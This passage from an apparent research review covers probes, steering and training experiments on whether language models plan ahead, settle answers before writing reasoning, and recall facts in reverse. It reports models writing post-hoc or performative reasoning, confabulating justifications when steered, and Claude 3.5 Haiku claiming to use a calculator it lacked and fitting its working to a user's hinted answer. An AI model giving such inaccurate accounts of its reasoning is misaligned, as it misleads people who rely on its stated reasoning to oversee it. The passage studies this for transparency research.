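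Part of the effect could still be breadcrumbs. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line about darkness is likely to end in "light" even if the model didn't plan it. The results for articles are harder to explain this way. When Maar and colleagues intervened at the question mark to steer models from an answer such as "eye" to one such as "heart", the models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. This happened in all 23 models, so even small models seem able to plan one word ahead, at least somewhat.

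A good rhyme alone doesn't show that a model planned it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku's carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Gemma seems to have chosen the rhyme at that point by combining the sound of the first line with its theme of compulsion.

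### Length, steps and final choices

Other researchers have looked for features of an entire response. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. They then let it respond and trained small probes to predict features of the response, including:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
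- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the option that the model would choose after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct.

For models trained to follow instructions, the probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values. The probes also beat random guessing on the animals, the choices and the correctness of answers. They worked less well, but still worked, on new datasets for the same tasks. Predictions of lengths and animals were better for larger models within a family. During the response, probes for the animal and for correctness were accurate at first, got worse in the middle and improved again towards the end. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were much less accurate than the probes.

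Dong and colleagues call this planning, but they leave open whether the activations influence the response. A probe that beats random guessing may simply be picking up properties of the prompt. For example, a maths problem with five quantities usually takes more steps than one with two, and a person could guess that from the problem alone.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) offers a way to measure this effect. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model's activations predicted which prompts would derail the model's responses, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. An identical probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced those responses, so much of the signal was available to any competent reader of the prompt. The larger model's activations added about 14 points, and part of that gain may come from the larger model reading the prompt in more detail.

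On the story task, Hanna and Ameisen's probes predicted the animal about as well as Dong and colleagues' had. They then intervened by replacing all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the story switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all. The text before the animal was also too generic to suggest a plan. One story introduced "a small, curious fox," but "small" and "curious" could describe many other animals.

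This is fairly strong evidence against a plan at the position the probes examined. It doesn't rule out a plan spread over several positions, since the model could still consult the rest of the prompt. The test also covered only the animals, so it doesn't settle the results on length, steps and final choices. Similar doubts apply to *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025), which decodes upcoming text from a model's activations.

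Probes can also find shortcuts that have nothing to do with the model. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe to look for traces of the paths a model did not take in simple artificial environments. The probe identified them in 2% of cases, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. In a follow-up, Sion found that a probe could succeed by working out which option the model had chosen and naming the other. With that shortcut removed, accuracy was 52%, indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Sion points out that this failure doesn't prove the model ignored the other paths, because a different probe might have found them.

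### How far ahead models plan, and what they plan

How far ahead a model plans depends on the task, as it does for human speakers. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different tasks. They compressed the models' activations into short codes and measured the mutual information between the codes for the prompt and those for later decisions. They chose this method over probes because a probe's own learning can distort the result. When the models wrote sentences in an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens.

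It lasted much longer when the models had to find a path through a network from a list of its connections. On short paths, the activations held more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first, as if the models were working backwards from the goal. They also held more information about a correct path the models didn't take than about a dead end. These measurements are correlations, so they don't show that the models used the information.

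The interventions found planning over shorter distances. When choosing an article, models planned the word right after it, while the rhymes planned by Haiku and Gemma-3-27B were roughly six to eight tokens away. Current models may plan further ahead, because planning generally increased with size and these models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. But size isn't the only factor. Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the rhyme information at the line break, even though the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did.

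Most of these plans concern form, but Nainani and colleagues found some that concern method. They examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve, and classified 13 as planned, 11 as improvised and the rest as undecided. In one task, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote any code. Suppressing this feature made the model start a different program, which never sorted the digits and failed the tests. Anyone who read the original program could still see the sorting.

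Some planned words are answers. "Accountant" answers the question about financial records, and the 1 in the example with the dogs is the result of a subtraction. In both cases, the model works out the answer before it writes a word that has to agree with it. This hides no reasoning from the reader, because none was expected before the answer. But if the same kind of mechanism planned further ahead, it could shape several sentences of reasoning to fit an answer.

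Dong and colleagues' multiple-choice test is the only planning result described here in which an explanation came between the question and the answer. The explanation was a single short sentence, and some of the questions were easy. One was where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and the options included "populated areas" and "the desert". A model could probably answer that in one forward pass, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model would choose its answer early on a problem that requires written steps.

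## Reading activations: answers settled before the reasoning is written

If a model chooses its answer as early as Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhymes, the reasoning it then writes may not affect the answer. Researchers have tested whether this happens in left-to-right models by using probes and steering on answers instead of words, and by making models answer at different points in their reasoning.

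### Probes before the first word of reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small open models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism (like an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion fitted a few premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a claim about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, just before the model began to reason.

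They sorted 500 training questions per task by the answer the model eventually gave, averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question gets a high score if its activations point in a similar direction to w. The team judged these probes by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen question it will answer "no". Suppose two "yes" questions score 0.8 and 0.4, and two "no" questions score 0.5 and 0.1. The "yes" question scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

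These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models:

| Task | AUC of the probe | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Social judgements | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Sports | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. We would expect this if the model can spot an anachronism in a single forward pass but has to work through a deduction's premises in writing. This is also good for oversight, because the answers that are hardest to read in advance tend to be the ones for which the model needs its reasoning. However, a low AUC doesn't prove that the answer depends on the reasoning. Gemma 2 2B had an AUC of only 0.688 on logical deduction, yet reasoning didn't improve its accuracy. It was probably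 guessing on many questions with or without reasoning.

To reach an AUC of 0.999, the probe must predict nearly all of Gemma 2 9B's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The model's final answers were right only 88% of the time, so a probe that detected only whether a sentence really contains an anachronism would have an AUC of about 0.88.

### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and steered along w towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they steered equally strongly in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than random steering in every model and task, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models. Random steering also changed up to about half of the answers, as happens when steering damages a model so badly that it guesses.

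The written reasoning often changed along with the answer. One model, steered towards "yes" on a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player and used this to justify its answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow from it, which they call non-entailment. For example, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

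Many steered replies were incoherent. In a random sample of 200, GPT-5-mini labelled 47 as confabulation (false premises), 40 as non-entailment (a conclusion that didn't follow) and 108 as both. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards the word "yes" or "no", which could explain the reply about limes. The experiment therefore shows that w influences answers, but not that the model had settled on an answer at the colon and then carried it through the reasoning.

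Cox and colleagues repeated the tests on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes did worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect even on that task. The researchers suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in their chains of thought.

That may depend on the model and the decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on each of two sets of tasks. Steering the activations at full strength reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and whether the change was towards or away from using the tool. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed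 none.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally replied that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, its reasoning mentioned the same problem but suggested that the volume tool might be what the user wanted, and the model set the volume to 100. Such replies show that a chain of thought can supply reasons for a decision imposed by someone else, much as people did in the choice blindness experiment. Steering had little effect on some other decisions. On one set of tasks, GLM-Z1-9B still used the tool in 89 of 100 cases when steered against it. The steering continued while the models wrote, as in the study by Cox and colleagues.

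### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked answers through the whole chain of thought in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used three methods to predict each model's final choice from the reasoning so far: a probe, forced answers like those Lanham and colleagues had used, and a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the text and reported which option, if any, the model seemed to favour.

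The probe had to combine activations from many tokens to predict the final choice. On DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy averaged 88% over the whole reasoning, while a probe that used one token at a time reached only 32%, little better than chance. The answer is therefore not present at every token, and a failed single-token probe would have been poor evidence that the model had no answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify a choice. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer more than 90% confidence immediately after the prompt. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because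 the text reads as if the model were still deciding when it is already confident.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that need several steps, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually. To compare the two sets, the team measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means the two improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

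The monitor's instructions explain some of the gap. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to give no prediction unless the text clearly favoured an option. A monitor without these instructions might have guessed the answer to an easy question sooner, but from its own knowledge rather than from what the model had written.

Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. On the recall questions, probes could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answer almost immediately, while probes on the smallest model in the family, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance. This fits Lanham and colleagues' results on model size.

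How early a decision can be read from a model's activations may also depend on whether the model is going to reason first. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. When it reasoned first, probes predicted its decision little better than the prompt text did until near the end of the chain of thought, when the AUC rose to 0.976. Without reasoning, the AUC was 0.997 before the model had written anything.

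### Backtracking and early exit

DeepSeek-R1 backtracked less often when it was already confident, which suggests that its performative reasoning was not all for show. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark each step where the model corrected itself, had a sudden insight or reconsidered. In 215 of the model's 522 replies to recall questions, the probe's confidence started above 90% and stayed there. The marked steps made up 2.0% of all steps in those replies and 4.5% in the others.

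They conclude that backtracking tends to express real uncertainty. The results support this as a tendency, but the confident replies still contained nearly half as much backtracking per step as the others. Individual instances of backtracking also didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were more common just after such a change on recall questions, but not on the hard questions. In GPT-OSS, they seemed to come before the change. Frequent backtracking therefore suggests that the model was unsure, but doesn't show when it changed its mind.

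The probes can also save computing power through early exit, where a developer stops the reasoning once the probe is confident enough and uses the probe's answer. According to Boppana and colleagues, this saves up to 80% of tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the hard ones with similar accuracy. With a threshold of 95% confidence, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on recall questions while writing 68% fewer tokens. Most of the reasoning on those questions was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer.

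### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Probes can show that a model's activations contain an answer, but not how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues, who found the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced the model's features through three calculations and compared what they found with the reasoning it wrote.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. Haiku's features indicated that it computed the square root of 64, and its written working used the same step. When the researchers changed the answer suggested in the prompt, Haiku second-guessed itself a little but still computed the square root of 64 as 8 and gave the right answer.

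Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and gave a number. The researchers found no trace of a calculation. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without caring about the truth. Their method misses part of what the model does, so they can't rule out some hidden computation. Haiku might, for example, be more likely to give numbers close to 1 or −1, which are the most common values of a cosine.

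In the last case, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's features combined the 4 from the hint with the upcoming multiplication by 5 to produce 0.8, which Haiku then wrote as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku wrote working that led to that answer instead.

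This is the clearest example of answer-first reasoning in a left-to-right model. Haiku wrote the cosine before the product but calculated it from the product, much as LLaDA fitted its prices for the glasses to a total of 48. Lindsey and colleagues don't know why Haiku relied on the hint in one problem and not in the other. As with the rhymes, their hand-picked cases don't show how often this happens.

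A model can also calculate correctly but wrongly describe how it did so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. It presumably learned that explanation from people's writing. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people draw their explanations from shared ideas.

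### Decodable is not the same as decided

A model may still change its answer after a probe can read it. In one question from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what a line of Python 3 code would print. It at first leaned towards the result that Python 2 would give, and the probe's confidence in that option reached 90%. At step 38, the model's reasoning turned to the differences between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Exiting early at 90% confidence would have returned the wrong answer.

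Cox and colleagues provide a stronger example. They replaced the models' reasoning with similar text that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, this changed between 52% and 78% of answers. The probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUC of 1.000 on that task, yet the model changed its answer in 78% of cases. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis instead, it changed its answer in only 6%. The model could answer without any reasoning, but it usually followed bad reasoning placed in its context. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly".

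*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) may have detected an early leaning towards an answer that the model did not go on to give. Qwen3-8B had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies, although the car has to be there. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. Either the model switched its answer very late or the oracle was wrong. The oracle's reliability is doubtful, because it recognised a recommendation to walk in 11 of 16 cases when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" but in only 2 of 16 when asked a more general question.

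A probe may also respond to a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at replies in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before the right one, and trained two probes on the activations just before that wrong name. One probe identified the name that came next 97% of the time (chance was 23%). The other identified the final answer only 22% of the time (chance was 19%). Towards the end of the reasoning, the accuracy of probes for the final answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it to 86% one token before. A researcher who saw only the 86% might have mistaken the model's preparation to write the next word for a decision about the answer.

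This problem doesn't seem to explain the results on easy questions. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, so they can't say which difference reversed the result. The problem is also less likely to affect Cox and colleagues' probes, since a model is not normally about to write its answer at the colon where its reasoning starts.

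*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) recommends that, before treating a decodable answer as a commitment, researchers check whether the model itself currently prefers it, whether that preference survives later steps, and whether changing the activations changes the result.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three reasoning models answer after every sentence of their chains of thought. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. The models often gave confident answers before this point that they later dropped, but the final answer stayed stable once they had passed it. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B.

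The team then altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model had to answer straight after the altered early text, whereas it could still read the intact early text when the later numbers were altered. Still, the result suggests that the answer depended on what the model wrote before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the models could solve without reasoning, so their results describe how answers form when reasoning is needed but don't show how often models need it.

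They also found that models often hedged and rechecked their work after the boundary, but this had little effect on the answer. This is compatible with the finding that backtracking is more common in uncertain replies, if models also hedge out of habit once they have settled on an answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) points out that forced answers show when a correct answer becomes available, but not whether the visible reasoning produced it.

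One result seems to contradict the pattern that answers form early mainly when reasoning isn't needed. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven sets of problems. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the model's activations favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps, and agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42).

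That correlation depends heavily on one set of planning problems, and a rank-based version was not statistically significant. The text also counted as having reached the answer as soon as the right words appeared anywhere in it, so a model that only listed its options could create a mismatch. But the finding may also reflect something real, because a model can need the first part of its reasoning to find an answer and then keep writing long afterward. In that case, the reasoning is useful overall but a poor guide to when the model found the answer.

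## Training experiments: learning facts in both directions

When Claude 3.5 Haiku made up the value of a cosine so that the product would match a suggested one, it worked backwards from a conclusion to a step that would lead to it. Left-to-right models have a well-known difficulty with recalling facts in reverse, which might suggest that they are badly suited to working backwards like this. Diffusion models have less of this difficulty, but whether that also makes them better at fitting reasoning to an answer depends on what causes the difficulty.

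### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, taught GPT-3 facts about fictional people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". They worded each fact in 30 ways but always kept the description and the name in the same order. After training on facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. After training on facts with the name first, it was right 50% of the time on questions in the same order and 0% of the time on questions in the reverse order. On those reversed questions, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set.

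This failure is called the reversal curse. Nothing the team tried removed it, including larger models, more data and extra facts that appeared in both orders. But the models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the curse affects only what a model stores in its weights during training.

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the curse in real knowledge. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name in these pairs, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have been trained to withhold information about private people. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed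 the same gap.

### What each training objective practises

Treat "A is B" as three tokens. A left-to-right model trains on it by reducing this sum:

−log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A, is)

The last term rewards the model for predicting B from A, but no term rewards it for predicting A from B, because the model has to predict A before it sees B. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) derive what happens when a one-layer left-to-right model trains on A followed by B. The probability of B after A approaches 1, while the probability of A after B stays at one divided by the vocabulary size, the same as a random guess. Real models do better on famous people, presumably because some of their training texts mention the parent first.

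Masked diffusion training gives practice in both directions. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, the paper that introduced LLaDA, pick a random masking rate t between 0 and 1 for each text, mask each token with probability t, and reduce

−(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the masked positions. Dividing by t stops heavily masked texts from counting more just because they contain more blanks.

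With three tokens, the model may have to predict any of them from any combination of the other two, which makes 12 different predictions, compared with three for a left-to-right model. One of the 12 is to fill the blank in "□ is B", so the model is trained to get from B to A. With L tokens there are L · 2^(L−1) predictions, or 5,120 for a text of ten tokens, compared with ten for a left-to-right model. The model is therefore trained on each prediction less often.

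Changing the training also helps left-to-right models. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learned by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with a bidirectional method raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

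### Poems in reverse

Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA on 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. The models were given one line and had to supply either the next line or the previous one, without extra training.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA recalled the previous line of a poem almost as accurately as the next one, while the left-to-right models lost half their accuracy or more in reverse. But LLaDA's gap is small largely because it did poorly on next lines. On previous lines it beat Qwen2.5 by only 4.4 points, which could be chance with 496 pairs. Qwen2.5 had also trained on about eight times as much text, so the two models had probably learned the poems to different degrees. The result is good evidence that LLaDA is not much better in one direction than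 the other, but weak evidence that it recalls previous lines better than Qwen2.5.

### Why the curse weakens but doesn't disappear

Researchers get a cleaner comparison by teaching models new facts in only one order. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on matching questions. They tested it with four questions about each pair.

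| Question | Correct reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |

The diffusion model still had trouble with reversed questions. But it did just as badly on "Whose child is A?", which runs from A to B like the training sentences and differs from them only in wording. Much of the loss therefore comes from how the question is worded rather than from its direction. He and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the model not having learned how "parent" and "child" relate, partly to one-sided data, and partly to names that span several tokens, which the model sometimes gets half right. Their training method, designed to address all three, raised accuracy on the two reversed questions by only 3.1 and 1.4 points in this test.

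Jeon and colleagues ask why reversal works at all in such experiments. The usual explanation, that masking trains the model to fill in "□ is B", is incomplete. A reversed question puts the blank after B, as in "B is □". The model hasn't practiced that form, and the objective alone doesn't explain why practice with one form should help with the other.

Their explanation separates what the model stores from how it finds it. In a diffusion model with one layer, a visible token B adds this amount to the score of A at a masked position:

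α · Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is how strongly B counts as evidence for A, and α is the attention weight from the masked position to B. In LLaDA and most current models, positional information affects only the attention weights, so Y(A, B) is the same whether B is to the left or right of the masked position.

As an invented example, suppose training on "□ is B" raises Y(A, B) from 0 to 4, and the blank's attention to B is 0.5 in the trained order and 0.25 in the reversed order. The score of A then rises by 2 in the trained order and by 1 in the reversed order. This multiplies the odds of A, relative to a token whose score hasn't changed, by about 7.4 and 2.7. Training therefore helps with the reversed question, but less than with the original, which fits the partial success in real models.

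Jeon and colleagues prove that training in one order strengthens Y(A, B), and that a small step in this direction also reduces the error on the reversed question. For attention, they prove only that the scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, under an assumption about activations that may not hold in practical models.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment that changed only how the model represents positions. The experiment trained one-layer models on strings that contained a pair such as "d" and "D", always with the lowercase letter first. In strings of ten tokens, a diffusion model with LLaDA's position method recovered the lowercase letter in the reversed order 43% of the time, while a left-to-right model never did. The diffusion model's accuracy fell to 12% with a method that mixes the position into the stored evidence, and rose to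 nearly 100% with one that disturbs attention less.

They also fine-tuned larger models on facts in one order. T-REx, one of their datasets, is a collection of general facts.

| Model | Parent to child, trained order | Reversed | T-REx, trained order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 76.7% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 62.0% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
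| Qwen-2.5 7B (left to right) | 89.9% | 0.5% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B (left to right) | 99.0% | 3.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

Qwen-3.5, a recent reasoning model, also shows the reversal curse, so the problem isn't limited to models from 2023. Dream may have done worse than LLaDA on T-REx because its developers converted it from a left-to-right model. The theory doesn't explain the failures on reworded questions, because it doesn't cover how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child".

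### One fact, two entries

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little sign that a model able to answer in both directions has learned a single fact it can use either way, as we assume people do. The paper compared three kinds of training: ordinary next-token prediction, masked prediction with text visible on both sides, and a method that gives a left-to-right model a masked copy of each fact before the full version. In the third, the model reads "□ > B" and then has to write "A > B", so it must produce A after seeing B.

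Most facts appeared in both directions during training, which taught the models that the relations were reversible. The test used other facts, which had appeared only as "A > B", and required the models to produce A from B. Models trained with next-token prediction scored close to zero on all four benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, the team also trained models without ever masking A.

| Benchmark | Masked prediction | Left-to-right with masked copies | A never masked |
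|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two masked methods also did better on the fourth benchmark, a hierarchy of made-up categories. The first two columns are not a fair comparison on the language tasks, because one uses BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the other Gemma-3 4B. The last column matters more because it shows that seeing text on both sides did not help unless training sometimes required the model to produce A. In a related test, the team always left B visible and masked only other tokens. The model used B at every training step to predict those tokens, yet it could not complete "A > □" afterwards, even though it had trained on text in that order.

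Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations a model uses to get from A to B with those it uses to get from B to A, and found that the two were far apart. A probe also couldn't reliably detect whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. With masked copies, the reverse looked like an unrelated fact, and with masked prediction it looked like another fact about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. The probe could detect only linear patterns, so the entries might still be linked in a more complicated way.

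After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", so they had learned more than that the two words go together.

This is compatible with the shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe. Y(A, B), the evidence that B gives for A, is used for both word orders, but Y(B, A), the evidence that A gives for B, is a different number that training has to strengthen separately. The theory also predicts the zeros in the last column, since Y(A, B) grows only when the model has to predict A. However, Coda-Forno and colleagues did not test a diffusion model. LLaDA's objective is close to BERT's, but BERT masks a fixed 15% of tokens and handles positions differently.

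### Reasoning backwards from a goal

Recalling a fact takes one step, while reasoning backwards can take many. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) describes two ways to build a chain of reasoning. Forward chaining combines known facts until the goal follows from them, and backward chaining breaks the goal into what would have to be true first.

Left-to-right models can do the second kind reasonably well. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 445 pairs of tasks about short programs. In the forward task, the model had to list the lines that a program would execute for a given input. In the backward task, it had to change the input so that the program would reach a line it had skipped. On the most complex programs, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60% of the forward tasks and 91% of the backward ones at the first attempt. On the simplest, it solved 92% and 94%. These scores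 rule out anything like the near-total failure of the reversal curse. They don't show that backward reasoning is easier, since the forward task is stricter. A single wrong line counts as failure there, while the backward task accepts any input that reaches the target. A model could also solve the backward task by guessing an input and following the program forwards.

*From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) reports that, on logic puzzles, a system that worked back from the hypothesis did 5.69% better on average than a version that worked forwards, because it followed fewer irrelevant branches. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 171 mathematics problems that are quicker to solve backwards. Small open models often ran out of space on these problems, and even GPT-5 sometimes missed cases or relied on assumptions it hadn't checked. To teach models to work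 backwards, the team had DeepSeek-R1 reverse ordinary problems and write the solutions, although it is a left-to-right model. For example, "What do three $2 pens cost?" would become "If three pens cost $6, what does one cost?" Training on these solutions improved accuracy and efficiency.

Models are still somewhat weaker in the backward direction even when the prompt contains all the information. *The Position Curse* (2026) describes models that could find an item by counting from the start of a list but not from the end. Qwen3.5-4B gave the same few answers no matter which position it had to count back to.

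It's unclear whether diffusion models are better at this kind of reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, who found that diffusion models did better than left-to-right models on complex planning and attributed this to better learning of subgoals. But *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) found that LLaDA and Llama 3.1 8B had the same accuracy on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A written plan improved both by 12.1 points. Seeing text on both sides helps only when the useful text comes later in the reply, so one reason for the equal accuracy may be that Countdown's target is in the prompt, where a left-to-right model has access to it at every step.

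### What reversal results imply for transparency

A reversal test measures whether a model has stored a single fact connecting two things and can recall it starting from a particular one, which involves no reasoning. Suppose a model writes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, that Tom Cruise starred in *Top Gun*, and that her son therefore starred in *Top Gun*. It may have taken these steps in order, or it may have chosen the film first and filled in the rest. A perfect score on reversal tests is compatible with both, just as the same distribution of texts is compatible with both factorizations.

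The reversal curse might make written reasoning more necessary in some cases. A model that can't get from Pfeiffer to her son directly could list famous actors and their mothers until it reaches her name, since it can reverse a fact once the fact is in its context. Its answer would then depend on the written text. A model that has stored the fact in both directions could answer directly and would have less need to write out its reasoning.

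Separate storage also means that a model's explanation can be true without describing how the model found its answer. If the model recalls from one entry that A's parent is B, then supports this by saying that B's child is A, the supporting statement may come from the other entry.

Learning in both directions plausibly makes post-hoc reasoning easier. When Nie and colleagues taught LLaDA to follow instructions, they masked random tokens in the example responses. In a worked solution, this often hides some of the steps but leaves the answer visible, so LLaDA practised writing steps that lead to a known answer. A left-to-right model trained on the same solutions always writes the steps before it sees the answer. LLaDA's practice may help explain why it could often write sound working for the answers that Horvitz and colleagues gave it. Its successor iLLaDA, described in *Improved Large Language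 Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026), is also trained to fill in masked parts of the prompt.

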